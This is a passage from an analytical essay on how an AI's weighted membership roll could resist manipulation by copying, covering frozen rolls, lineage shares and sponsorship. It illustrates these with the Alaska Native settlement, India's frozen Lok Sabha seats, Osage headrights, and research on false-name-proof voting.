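After 18 years, the oldest of these people can vote in most countries' elections, but the AI still gives them no weight. Blueberry's 2005 roll would already exclude more than 2.5 billion people, about a third of those alive today, but no copies. By 2045, when Dr. Evil makes his copies, it would exclude about half of the people alive.

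Many people left off the roll would have relatives on it who want good things for them, so their interests would have some indirect influence. But Yudkowsky's reasons for including infants apply equally to a child born the day after the roll closes.

### When listed members die

The simplest way to handle a death is to remove the person from the roll, but any rule that counts only the living rewards killing. On an open roll, a faction could usually get what it wanted by copying instead, which is easier and harms nobody directly. Freezing the roll makes copying useless but leaves the incentive to kill.

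Removing dead people from the roll also shifts weight even when nobody commits a crime. Life expectancy is about 85 years in Japan and about 55 in Nigeria. If the roll stayed in use for decades, weight would shift from Nigerian to Japanese members because Japanese people live longer on average.

The alternative is to let members keep their weight after they die. Alexandros thought that a cut-off date in the past would deal with genocide as well as copying, but it deals with genocide only if the victims keep their weight. The AI could consult a dead member directly if it had a good enough record of their mind. Arbital's base includes cryonics patients for roughly this reason. But most people who have died left only letters, photographs and other people's memories, so somebody else has to exercise their weight for them.

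Passing a dead member's place to an heir doesn't necessarily remove the reward for killing. Suppose a faction holds a fraction *s* of the places and kills one opponent. If the AI strikes the victim off, the faction gains about as much as if it had acquired *s* of an extra place. If the place passes to an heir who sides with the faction with probability *p*, the faction gains *p* of a place on average. So inheritance makes killing less attractive than striking the victim off does only when *p* is smaller than *s*, meaning that the heir is less likely to side with the faction than a randomly chosen member is. That will often be true, since families tend to share opinions, but a faction could look for victims whose children disagree with them.

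Zarncke compared the problem to a rich ancestor's will. He wrote that an heir who kills another heir after the ancestor's death usually loses his share, but one who kills earlier may keep it unless the will covers that case. A roll could include such a provision from the start, but it would not deter a killer who expects not to be caught or who cares more about his cause than his own place on the roll. The provision would have to apply to the entire faction that benefits, many of whose members might be innocent.

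A trustee with no stake in the result would be safer. The AI could serve as trustee by estimating what each dead member would have wanted, but it would have to rely on poor evidence for more and more of them. With roughly 60 million deaths a year, trustees would hold about 13% of the weight after 18 years. They would also have to represent members whose bodies survive but whose minds do not. For example, someone who cannot add copies of himself to the roll might put a copy of his mind into a neighbour's brain, and a roll that records only names would still count the neighbour.

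### Letting the first roll admit others

Blueberry meant the exclusions to be temporary. The first round would consult adults born before the cut-off, leaving out uploads, duplicates and people whose conception had involved a laboratory. This group's extrapolated volitions would then determine whom to add. NancyLebovitz objected in the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* that children may know things about what children need that adults have mostly forgotten. She also thought that excluding people conceived with technical help would lead to prejudice, which is one instance of the wider problem of judging persons by how they came to exist. Blueberry replied that "we lose nothing by being more conservative", because the first round would let in everyone the rule had wrongly left out. But if ten trillion hacked humans got into the first round by mistake, it would be too late to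 remove them.

Blueberry is right that the two mistakes differ in this way, but strictness is harmless only if the incumbents, the members who already count, agree to admit the others. They may have reasons to refuse. For example, if eight billion incumbents admit 2.3 billion newcomers, the incumbents' combined share of the weight falls from 100% to about 78%.

Incumbents might also refuse for unselfish reasons. Suppose they split 55% to 45% on some question, or 4.4 billion to 3.6 billion, and 70% of the newcomers agree with the smaller side. Admitting the newcomers reverses the result, to 5.09 billion against 5.21 billion. Members of the original majority who foresee this and believe they are right will expect the AI to do something worse if the newcomers get in. They could therefore vote to keep the newcomers out even if they care a great deal about the newcomers' welfare.

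A defender of the two-stage scheme could answer that extrapolation solves this problem. Wiser incumbents might see that fairness requires admitting others, as Yudkowsky hoped they would with animals. Arbital gives a related example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they told it to pursue their current values, it might arrange glorious deaths in battle forever, so they should ask it for what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments. Arbital adds that if our descendants would predictably want something else a million years from now, the AI should take that into account too.

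But admission, like equal weight, matters only where people would still disagree after extrapolation, and in those cases the people already on the roll have the strongest reason to refuse it. Children born after the cut-off would probably be admitted, because most of them have parents on the roll, but a mind that somebody designed from scratch for honest reasons might have no relatives there.

The result also depends on the default when incumbents can't agree. If admission needs the strong agreement that CEV normally requires, a modest minority can keep newcomers out. The designers could reverse the default and admit everyone except those to whom the incumbents strongly object. Dr. Evil would still fail, because he has one vote in the first round and nearly everyone else would object to his trillion copies. A sect that designed a million contented believers might succeed, since fewer people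 would object. Under either default, the AI should settle the membership before it does anything irreversible, because newcomers admitted later would have no say in what had already been done.

### Shares for Alaska Natives

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 used a frozen roll. It settled Native land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars to new corporations that Alaska Natives would own. The government enrolled Natives who were alive on 18 December 1971, the day the Act became law, and each generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation. Children born after that date, who became known as the "afterborn", received none, though they could inherit shares from relatives.

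Amendments that became law in 1988 allowed each corporation's shareholders to vote to issue new shares to the afterborn. This was two-stage admission in which existing shareholders stood to lose money, because new shares divide the same dividends among more people. Shareholders of the Arctic Slope Regional Corporation approved new shares fairly soon afterwards, and Sealaska's shareholders did so in 2007, when the oldest afterborn were 35. The amendments also let corporations issue new shares that lapse when the holder dies, so an afterborn shareholder might have no shares to leave to their own children.

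So incumbents do sometimes vote to dilute their own stake, though they can take decades to do it and may offer newcomers worse terms. The Alaskan shareholders were also voting largely on whether to admit their own children and grandchildren, which is about the easiest case for incumbents to accept.

### India's frozen seats

India has frozen each state's share of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The constitution originally called for redistributing the seats after every census. The total rose from 494 seats in 1952 to 543 in 1973, according to Hindustan Times' *Delimitation reset to redraw India’s electoral contours*, and hasn't changed since. According to Business Standard's *Delimitation Bill* (2026), an amendment in 1976 fixed each state's seats based on the 1971 census until the first census after 2000. Another in 2001 extended the freeze until the first census after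 2026. The aim was to keep states from losing seats because they had curbed their population growth.

Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?* reports that the Hindi-speaking belt had 1.64 times the south's population in 1971 and 2.17 times in 2011, and that official projections put the ratio at 2.63 by 2036. If India redistributed the existing seats by the 2011 census, Kerala would fall from 20 to 15 and Tamil Nadu from 39 to 32, while Bihar would rise from 40 to 46 and Uttar Pradesh from 80 to 89. On these figures, a person in Kerala currently has about one and a half times as much representation as a person in Bihar.

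States that benefit from the freeze have tried to keep it. *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation* (Mohan, 2025) describes a meeting in Chennai where leaders of several states demanded that the freeze last another 25 years, and one politician proposed making it permanent. Mohan also reports that the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh had recently urged young couples to have more children. He was worried about the state's falling fertility rate, but a coming reallocation by population gives any state another reason to want more births.

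In April 2026 the government tried to end the freeze with a constitutional amendment that would also have raised the maximum number of seats from 550 to 850. In The Indian Express' *Women's quota*, the law minister says the freeze "served an important policy purpose", but that population growth and migration have since produced wide disparities between constituencies. The amendment failed to get the majority it needed. Hindustan Times reports that a later draft would instead keep each state's share of the seats fixed until 2051. If parliament passes it, a freeze originally meant to last about 25 years will last 75.

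The members who vote on the freeze hold seats allocated under it, so the over-represented states have extra votes on whether to keep it. Those extra votes alone did not decide the vote in April. A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast, and the southern states, with about 24% of the seats, could not have blocked it without allies. Still, the Indian case gives less reason than the Alaskan one to expect incumbents to reopen a roll to other people's children.

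Another weakness of India's rule is that the government can change when the freeze ends, because the freeze lasts until the first census after 2026 and the government controls when a census takes place. According to the Indian Express, that census would normally have been the one in 2031, but the 2021 census was delayed and is now due in 2027. An AI's designers could avoid this weakness, which affects any roll that reopens after an event whose timing someone controls.

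### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people disadvantaged by these two freezes still had some say. A child born in Bihar can grow up to vote there, though the vote counts for somewhat less than it should. Afterborn Alaskans lacked shares in a corporation but could still vote as American citizens. People left off the roll for controlling a superintelligence might have no comparable influence elsewhere, because the AI could determine so much of what happens to them.

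Congress could amend the Alaskan roll without the shareholders' permission because it had authority over the corporations. There may be no such authority over a superintelligence, in which case its roll could be reopened only if the designers had included a way to do so at the start.

If digital minds doubled in number every week, a roll that included some of them could also become badly out of date within a month. Their population would grow by a third in three days, whereas the ratio of the Hindi belt's population to the south's took forty years to rise by about that much. Fewer places would open up through death than among humans today. An Alaskan born after the cutoff could hope to inherit shares, but if the AI cured ageing, or if the members were software, the people on the first roll might keep their places indefinitely.

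## Lineage shares divided among copies and descendants

A frozen roll gives newcomers no weight. A milder rule gives them part of the weight their lineage already has. If a member with a weight of one makes a copy, the member and the copy each have a weight of one half. The total weight stays the same however many copies anyone makes, so copying can't increase a side's share.

Someone proposed this rule in 2013 in an online discussion of democracy among emulated minds (uploads). Existing voters would keep their votes, but anyone who copied themselves, in software or biologically, would split their voting power with the copy. Copies would presumably start with their original's political opinions, so copying alone wouldn't shift politics. Shulman and Bostrom later mentioned the same rule as one possible constitutional change to stop people from winning elections by making "voting-clones".

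A later forum comment applied this to uploads. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits the person's vote. If the brain survives, the person and the upload share one vote, and they must decide whether to divide it, give it to one of them or cast it together. Identical twins still get a vote each, because nobody has ever been able to produce enough twins to win an election.

### Splitting, merging and dying

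When a member of weight *w* makes *k* copies at once, each of the *k* + 1 resulting minds has a weight of *w*/(*k* + 1). If a member of weight one and all his copies double in number ten times, each of the 1,024 resulting minds has a weight of 1/1,024. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would have a total weight of one.

That result depends on when the rule starts. The 2013 version lets everyone keep the vote they already have, so copies that exist when the rule starts might each keep a full vote. As with a frozen roll, the designers would need to start the rule before copying is possible, or find a way to trace existing copies back to their originals.

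The order of copying also matters. Suppose Ann copies herself, and the copy then copies itself. If each act of copying divides only the copier's share, Ann has a half and the other two have a quarter each, although all three may be nearly identical. Ann keeps her half however many copies the other branch makes. Pooling the lineage's weight and giving each of them a third might seem fairer, but it would let Dr. Evil's trick work inside a lineage. If the first copy's branch grew to 99 minds, Ann's share would fall from a half to 1% without her doing anything. A lineage that cast one joint vote would face the same problem if it gave each member an equal say in how to vote.

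Dividing a person's weight equally among the resulting copies prevents anyone from creating a person with no say. If the designers let people choose the division, someone could make a copy and give it nothing, and the copy's consent would not mean much if its maker had adjusted its wishes first. An equal split also suits someone about to be duplicated. As one participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out, an emulated mind has no reason beforehand to care more about one of the two resulting minds than the other.

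When copies merge, the resulting AI can hold the sum of their weights, so nobody gains by splitting before a vote and merging afterwards. Deleting a copy raises the same problem as a death on a frozen roll, which is what to do with the leftover weight. If it goes to the nearest surviving copies, a copy in conflict with its siblings has a motive to delete them, so giving the weight to a trustee might be safer.

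An AI could divide a person's voting weight among their copies without dividing everything else the person has. Another proposal from 2013 would have made anyone who created an illegal copy lose all their legal rights, including property, to the copy. Someone asked what would happen with a hundred copies, since a hundredth of one person's property and welfare payments might not be enough to live on. An AI could give each copy a hundredth of a vote and still guarantee them all a decent life, though that would cost a hundred times as much as supporting one person.

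### Ordinary families

The rule could apply to children as well as copies. Suppose two parents, each with a weight of one, have two children, and the family divides its weight equally, so each of the four has a half. When the parents die, their combined weight of one passes to the children, who end up with one each. With four children, each of the six family members starts with a third, and the children end up with a half each.

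In general, if a couple has *c* children, each child ends up with a weight of 2/*c*. The effect compounds over generations if families stay the same size and people marry into families like their own. The table gives each person's weight after all the earlier generations have died.

| Children per couple | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
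| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

After three generations, someone from the one-child families would have 64 times the weight of someone from the four-child families. For whole populations, the effect resembles that of India's freeze on parliamentary seats.

The designers could instead divide weight only among copies and give every newborn child a weight of one, as the forum comment about uploads does. The comment also warns that the original problem returns if anyone finds a way to produce voters much faster, more cheaply or more predictably than by raising a child. A designed mind in an infant's body might qualify as a newborn, so an exemption for births would have to define an ordinary birth.

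The rules must also cover members who die without children. If a thousand childless supporters of a movement leave their weight to its leader, the leader ends up with the weight of 1,001 members. The movement's total weight is unchanged, but all of it now depends on one person's opinions, and a rich person could pay people for such bequests. Letting the weight lapse prevents both problems, but it rewards anyone who kills a childless opponent.

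### Why splitting doesn't pay in averages and bargains

When the AI takes a weighted average, a member who wants 80% of the land left wild contributes 80% times his weight. Two copies of him, each with half his weight, together contribute the same amount. The result changes only if one of them changes his mind.

Bargains take slightly more work. In a weighted Nash bargain, the AI raises each member's gain *gᵢ* to the power of the member's weight *wᵢ*, and picks the agreement with the highest product:

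*g*₁^*w*₁ × *g*₂^*w*₂ × … × *gₙ*^*wₙ*.

Suppose a member with weight *w* and gain *g* becomes *k* members with the same wishes, so that each has weight *w*/*k* and the same gain. Together they contribute

(*g*^(*w*/*k*))^*k* = *g*^*w*,

because the exponents add up to *w*. The product is the same as before for every possible agreement, so the AI picks the same one. In the unweighted bargain, replicating a party *k* times multiplied its exponent by *k*. Here, dividing the weight by *k* exactly cancels that advantage.

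The result also holds if the copies consume their lineage's share privately and each gains only *g*/*k*. Their combined contribution to the product becomes *g*^*w* divided by *k*^*w*, which lowers the product by the same factor for every agreement, so the lineage gets the same share as before and each copy gets less.

Dividing weight does not stop the earlier trick of manufacturing a mind that gains only from one outcome. Even with a millionth of one member's weight, that mind could rule out every other outcome, because its gain of zero raised to the power of a millionth is still zero. A weighted bargain therefore also needs lotteries or some other way to compromise.

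### Splitting weight in votes

Splitting a lineage's share among copies makes no difference to a yes-or-no vote if the copies vote the same way, because their weights add up to the original's. But it can matter if a proposer must win members over one at a time and each can ask for something in return.

Economists measure this kind of influence with the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which is based on members joining a coalition one by one in a random order. The member who brings the coalition's combined weight up to the *quota*, the weight needed to pass a proposal, is *pivotal*. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal, so the indices add up to one.

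If three members have weights 2, 1 and 1 and the quota is 4, everyone has to join, so whoever comes last is pivotal and each member has a power index of 1/3. If the heaviest member splits into two copies of weight 1, each of the four members has an index of 1/4. The split raises the two copies' combined power from the original member's 1/3 to 1/2, because each copy can now separately refuse to join.

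With a quota of 3, the same split reduces the heaviest member's power. He is pivotal whenever he comes second or third, so his index is 2/3 before the split. Afterward there are again four equal members, and his copies together have an index of only 1/2. He loses power because the other two members, who could pass nothing without him before, now need only one of his copies.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives limits on how much a member can gain or lose by splitting into two. In a body of *n* members, such a split can multiply the member's Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than two. At worst, it multiplies the index by 2/(*n* + 1), so a member of a large body can lose nearly all of its index by splitting badly. A split into two can at most double a member's *Banzhaf index*, which is the number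 of coalitions the member can turn from losing to winning, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Larger splits can have larger effects. Suppose two members have a weight of 5 each and the quota is 6, so each needs the other. If one splits into five copies of weight 1 each, the copies' combined index falls from the original member's 1/2 to 1/6, because the other member now needs only one of them. Under a rule that requires everyone to agree, splitting raises the index instead. If one of three members splits into a hundred copies, they hold 100 of the 102 places, and their combined index is 98%, up from the original member's 33%, with no increase in weight.

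A would-be manipulator must therefore calculate whether a split would help before making it. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a member has any beneficial split is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is sure to answer quickly in every case. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) strengthened this result for the Shapley–Shubik index by showing that the problem is at least as hard as any in probabilistic polynomial time, a class that researchers believe extends beyond NP.

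Such proofs concern the hardest cases, and typical cases are easy. Aziz and colleagues generated random voting bodies of 5 to 24 members and tried every way of splitting a member's weight into two whole numbers. In over 95.5% of the bodies, at least one split raised the member's Shapley–Shubik index. But fewer than 40% of all splits did so, and most weakened the member. They concluded that such attacks pose a real problem in many settings.

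Under shared control, whether members gain by splitting their weight among copies depends on how the AI uses the weights. Aziz and colleagues mainly studied systems that reward members according to their power. An AI that divided resources by a power index would reward well-chosen splits, but if it only added up the weights for and against a proposal, copies that voted alike would gain nothing from the split. With eight billion members of similar weight and a simple majority rule, each member's index would in any case be almost proportional to their weight.

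### What descendants give up

This rule mostly burdens the copies rather than the person who made them. Suppose a woman makes 1,023 copies of herself to finish an urgent job. A century later the copies are clearly different people, with their own careers, friends and opinions. Each copy still has a weight of 1/1,024, which she did not choose and cannot change, while a neighbour whose ancestor never made a copy has a weight of one.

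A useful test for arrangements like this, suggested by Shulman and Bostrom, is whether we could endorse them for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Their suggestion about shared voting power passes fairly easily when someone has just made exact duplicates of themselves. But few people would accept giving a woman half a vote because she has three siblings, and copies become more like siblings the longer they live separate lives.

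One reply is to let copies gain weight as they diverge. This would require a way to measure how different two minds are. If the extra weight came from the rest of the lineage, the 1,024 people would still have a combined weight of one. If it came from everyone else, the lineage's total would no longer be fixed, and a patient person could make copies now to gain extra weight later.

In the 2013 discussion, one participant thought that a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to game, and another pointed out that people could design emulated minds not to diverge. A third considered having the government specify how each copy must differ from its maker so that it would vote differently, but thought that the government might as well then abolish voting and set the policy itself.

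Fixed lineage shares also give people who care about a cause a reason to make copies that will never change their minds. If half of someone's copies come to support the other side, half of the original share goes to that side. Parents face the same risk when they pass on their shares, but they can't design their children's opinions.

### The Osage headrights

The Osage of Oklahoma lived under a version of this rule for decades. The Osage Allotment Act (U.S. Congress, 1906) limited the tribe's legal membership to the people on its roll on 1 January 1906 and children born to them before 1 July 1907. It divided most of the tribe's land and its funds equally among these members but reserved the minerals for the tribe as a whole. Each member's share of the mineral income became known as a headright and could pass to heirs.

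*The Will of the People* (Dennison, 2025) describes how Osage votes were tied to headrights. The roll had 2,229 names. Osage leaders said 244 of them were fraudulent, but the federal government kept the full roll. People born after the cut-off had no vote unless a relative died and left them part of a headright. If a holder's two children inherited equally, each received half a headright and half a vote.

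The Department of the Interior (1958) noted that every Osage with an interest in the mineral estate then had an equal vote, however small the interest. A parent who left one headright to four children could therefore turn one vote into four. The Department proposed to weight each ballot by the voter's headright interest, mainly so that the Osage "stockholders" would have a say in proportion to what they owned. The change also stopped the division of a headright from creating extra votes.

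The weighted ballots were tedious to count. Their values often ran to many decimal places, according to the Department of the Interior's *Rules Changed for Osage Tribal Elections* (1962), and new regulations cut most of them to two. Interests below a hundredth of a headright kept their full value, since two decimal places would have reduced them to zero.

Dennison tells the story through Tony, a member of the commission that prepared the later reforms. When he was young, Tony never wanted a vote, because he could get one only after a parent died. The cut-off also divided families, since an older child on the roll had land, income and a vote, while a sibling born later had none of them. For about twenty years, holders could leave their headrights to anyone, and some went to churches, lawyers and famous actors. Neither these new owners nor the Osage descendants who might otherwise have inherited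 the shares could vote in tribal elections, so the total voting weight fell.

By the early 2000s, nearly 16,000 of about 20,000 people with Osage ancestry had no vote. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs noted in *Senate Report 108-343* (2004) that they included some "full-blooded Osages". Defenders said that people without headrights only had to wait their turn, and that the system left decisions to elders with a more mature understanding of Osage politics and history. Opponents also argued that expanding membership was merely a way to redistribute the oil money.

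Much of the exclusion came from passing on votes only at death. If parents had shared their votes with each child at birth, the children of voters would have had a fraction of a vote from the start. But that would not have helped people whose parents or grandparents had lost a headright or left it to someone else.

In *Public Law 108–431* (2004), the U.S. Congress reaffirmed the Osage tribe's right to decide its own membership and form of government, provided that nobody's mineral share shrank. The tribe could now extend the vote without dividing the oil money among more people. At the community meetings that followed, one speaker suggested a different kind of lineage share, in which a person who was one-quarter Osage would have a quarter of a vote. In a November 2005 referendum, voters chose to let all adult Osages vote and rejected any minimum degree of Osage ancestry.

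A second referendum made the new constitution law in 2006, as Osage News reports in *Conflicting views over recent OMC draft resolution and letter to BIA*. The constitution, as published by the Osage Nation (2021), makes all lineal descendants of the Osages on the 1906 roll eligible for membership. Headrights still matter in elections for the separate council that manages the minerals. Under the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Election of Officers of the Osage Minerals Council* (2021), the Bureau supplies a list of headright owners so that the council's election board can identify voters.

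The Osage stopped dividing a fixed number of votes among heirs in elections for the tribal government. Large families can now gain votes relative to small ones, but only as fast as their children reach voting age.

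## Creators paying for new members out of their own share

Dividing a lineage's share can leave a newcomer with a thousandth of a vote. Under a sponsorship rule, every newcomer gets a full weight of one, but nobody may create a member until a sponsor has given something up in exchange for that weight. Sponsors could give up some of their own weight or pay money.

### Paying in weight

Suppose ten members, each with a weight of one, want to create an eleventh. Each gives up 0.1, so the newcomer has 1, the original members keep 0.9 each, and the group's total is still 10. A member acting alone can create only one newcomer with a weight of one, and then has no weight left. Dr. Evil could replace himself with one copy, but a trillion copies would need a trillion units of weight, and humanity has only about eight billion.

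If the newcomer wants the same things as her sponsors, adding her doesn't change the results of averages, weighted Nash bargains or simple votes. The same is true when a member splits a share among copies.

The problem is that the sponsors' loss of influence depends on how obedient the newcomer is. If she is certain to agree with them, their side still has a weight of 10. If she makes up her own mind and joins the other side, they are down to 9 and their opponents have gained 1. Sponsors who care about influence can therefore add a loyal supporter without losing any, but they risk losing some by adding someone independent.

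Sponsors might also be deceived. Suppose a man persuades nine of his opponents to help him sponsor a mind that seems neutral but secretly shares his views. Each of the ten gives up 0.1 so that the new mind has a weight of 1. His side goes from 1 to 1.9, while his opponents go from 9 to 8.1.

Bribery would be simpler. One vote among eight billion almost never decides anything, so many people might sell part of theirs cheaply. At $50 for a tenth of a unit, someone with $500 billion could fund a billion supporters and control an eighth of the total weight. The AI could forbid payments to sponsors, but it would have to distinguish bribes from gifts between friends.

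Ordinary parents would find the rule harsh. A couple who gave their first child a full unit from their own shares would keep half a unit each. Doing the same for a second child would leave them with no say, and they would need outside sponsors for a third. Under lineage shares, the couple and their three children could at least divide two units among themselves.

Since the total never grows, no more than eight billion people could have full weight at once. The AI could give newcomers the weight that members leave when they die, but births exceed deaths by about 70 million a year, so the living would have to give up about that many units in the first year. If everyone gave up an equal amount, each person would lose less than 0.01 units, far less than parents would lose if the weight came only from them. But this would also let anyone who makes new members shift nearly all of the loss to strangers.

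### Paying in money

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Some would create enormous numbers of children they could not support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a society might respond by issuing permits under a quota, or by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.

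John Stuart Mill defended a similar requirement in *On Liberty*. He held that a state may forbid couples to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family (quoted in Olsaretti, *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*).

A bond of this kind protects the welfare budget but does little to stop creators from inflating the count. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to cost much less than supporting a human brain and body, so the bond for a manufactured member would be low. If the maker got the bond back once the mind could support itself, he would lose only the interest.

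To protect the count, the price has to reflect the influence that a new member brings. Suppose that complete control of the AI is worth *V* dollars to someone, and that a share of control is worth the same share of *V*. With *n* members of equal weight, his first copy raises his lineage's share by about 1/*n*, so it pays him to make one whenever the price is below

*V* / *n*.

If control is worth $800 trillion to him and there are eight billion members, each copy must cost at least $100,000. At $1,000, he would want to keep making copies until he had about 72 billion of them and 90% of the weight, since each copy up to that point is worth more to him than it costs.

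Nobody has the $72 trillion this would take, so in practice his wealth would limit how many copies he could buy. With $500 billion he could buy 500 million, or about 6% of the total weight, while someone with $5,000 could buy five. These limits assume the creator can't borrow, but investors might lend to a man who was about to control part of a superintelligence.

A price high enough to stop him would also apply to everyone else. A couple who wanted one child would have to pay the same $100,000, which is more than most of the world's households own. The designers could charge less for ordinary births, but they would need a reliable way to identify them.

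### Voting when extra identities have a price

*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) works out how much charging for extra votes helps in the simpler case of one person voting under several names. It assumes two options and voters who each strictly prefer one of them. Winning is worth 1 to a voter and losing is worth 0. The first vote is free, and each further vote costs *c*. The paper considers anonymous, neutral rules under which voting is never worse for a voter than abstaining.

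Instead of flipping a coin whenever anyone disagrees, as it must when extra votes are free, the best such rule gives the leading option a probability of

½ + *c* × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1, and an option that gets every vote still wins outright. With *c* = 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by five to two wins 95% of the time. Nobody gains by cheating, because an extra vote costs *c* and improves a voter's chances by at most *c*.

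Wagman and Conitzer prove that this rule follows the majority at least as closely as any other rule of this kind, whatever the votes. They also prove that if each voter's preference is an independent random draw, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. This is because a lead of 1/(2*c*) votes guarantees the result, and in a very large electorate the lead is almost always bigger than that.

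For a population of eight billion, the price can therefore be tiny compared with the value of winning. If the members split 51% to 49%, the majority leads by 160 million votes and is sure to win if *c* is at least one part in 320 million. For someone who would pay a trillion dollars to win, that is about $3,100 per vote.

The designers need to know only a minimum cost that holds for all voters, not each voter's exact cost. But *c* is the cost relative to the value of winning, so the minimum depends on whoever would pay the most to win. A single voter who valued winning at a quadrillion dollars, and had the money to act on it, would make *c* a thousand times smaller and the lead needed for certainty a thousand times larger.

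The good result also depends on each cheat paying alone. Suppose there are two votes on each side and *c* is 0.15. A third vote for option A costs 0.15 and raises A's chance of winning by 0.15, which benefits both of A's supporters. If they split the cost, each pays 0.075 for a gain of 0.15.

Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands groups who share costs this way. It responds much less to the votes, as these figures for *c* = 0.15 show.

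| Votes | Chance that the leader wins if cheats pay alone | Chance if cheats can share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 4 to 2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5 to 2 | 95% | 66.25% |

Larger electorates don't solve this. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time as the number of voters grows. The factions that matter most here could easily share costs. A billion people could fund a million-dollar copy for a tenth of a cent each.

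The theory is also less developed beyond two options. For three, Wagman and Conitzer found a best rule by assuming that each option gets at least one vote and that voters care only about their favourite. They could not extend it to four or more. Their later paper, *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014), returned to two options and allowed arbitrary costs of obtaining identities.

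### Dividing a prize when extra identities have a price

An AI might divide resources among its members as well as counting their votes. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study a reward *R* that is split equally among all the identities that turn up. A player with *x* identities, facing *y* identities that belong to others, gets

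*Rx* / (*x* + *y*) − *cx*,

where *c* is the cost of each identity. In their example, the reward is 10, an identity costs 0.1, and the others have three identities between them. One identity earns the player 2.4 and two earn 3.8. The formula gives the highest payoff, about 6.8, at 14 identities.

The others can do the same. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that this game has an equilibrium in which every player makes about *R*(*m* − 1)/(*cm*²) identities, where *m* is the number of players. With four players, that is 18 or 19 each. Each player gets a quarter of the reward, as they would with one identity each, but together they spend about three quarters of the reward on making identities. At a price of 1.5 per identity, fifteen times higher, a second identity would cost as much as it earned, so no player would have a reason to make one.

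If the designers can't count on any particular price for creating an identity, they can shrink the reward as more identities join. Someone with two identities collects two shares, so each share must at least halve whenever another identity joins. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that, with *m* identities and a reward of *R*, the most generous scheme of this kind pays out *mR*/2^(*m*−1) in total. Four honest players would together get half of the reward, ten would get about 2%, and eight billion would get almost nothing. An AI that divided resources among members would therefore need either a real price for adding members or some way to know who created them.

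Unlike a fake account, which does whatever its owner wants, a copy acts for itself, and this sometimes makes copies more useful to their creator. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give an example in which companies sell the same product and the market price falls as total output rises. A company would gain nothing by selling under several names. But if it can commit to setting up subsidiaries that compete independently, and it faces ten rivals, it does best with eleven subsidiaries. Its profit then rises from about 0.7 to about 2.3 in the example's units, because the rivals respond to the crowded market by cutting their own output.

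They also prove a general limit for games of this type with identical players, bounded payoffs and a further technical condition. If identities are cheap enough, using a single identity can be best for every player only when the players' combined payoff is at most on the order of *m*/2^*m*. So a bargaining system that is safe against fake accounts might still reward someone for making copies who bargain for themselves.

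### Who should pay for a new person

Under sponsorship, people who choose to create someone must provide the new member's share out of their own. Political philosophers have argued about whether parents should, in fairness, likewise have to cover both their children's upbringing and the share of resources those children can claim as adults.

Eric Rakowski thinks parents should provide for their children out of their own share. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023) quotes him as saying that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Particular people decide to have them, so he asks what right two people have to make everybody else settle for less than a fair share. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) similarly holds that parents must ensure that their offspring do not adversely affect other people's equality rights and duties.

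Hillel Steiner and Vallentyne defend this view with an example that Olsaretti discusses. Two people have 30 units of resources each. If one of them uses up 20, he can't demand an equal share of the remaining 40, because he was entitled only to an equal start and has already had it. Steiner and Vallentyne think the same applies if he creates another person instead of using up his resources. Olsaretti sets out what happens when he has a child who then has a child.

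| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| Everyone shares the cost | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Only parents pay | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The last row applies the sponsorship rule for a lone creator to resources instead of weight. The parent gives up everything so that the child can have a full share, and the child must later do the same.

Paula Casal and Andrew Williams also think that parents should ideally pay, but they make an exception when other people benefit from the child. Children grow up to work and pay taxes, so people who enjoy these benefits without contributing may be free riding. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in this argument but prefers a related one, based on the fact that societies deliberately share out the benefits of children. For instance, a pension system that supports everyone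 in old age pays the childless out of the earnings of other people's children. If a society shares the benefits, justice may require it to share the costs too. Shields (2025) argues that even then there are important limits on how much non-parents must contribute.

Elford questions whether equality supports charging parents at all. He distinguishes the complaint that a person is worse off than others through no choice of their own from the complaint that somebody has imposed a cost on them. In the example above, sharing leaves everyone with 15. The non-parent has lost 15 units but isn't worse off than anyone else, so his complaint has to be about the imposed cost. That complaint needs a further argument to show that he had a right to keep all 30.

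The case for sharing is weaker for weight than for money, because a new member can't increase everyone's share of the vote the way a new worker can make everyone richer. Olsaretti notes that the case for charging parents applies when resources are scarce and nobody can increase the supply, which is true of weight. People who benefit from a newcomer's work have a reason to help pay for her schooling, but it is less clear that they owe her part of their vote. If they do, it is probably because she will have to live under the AI's decisions, which is true whether or not her work benefits them.

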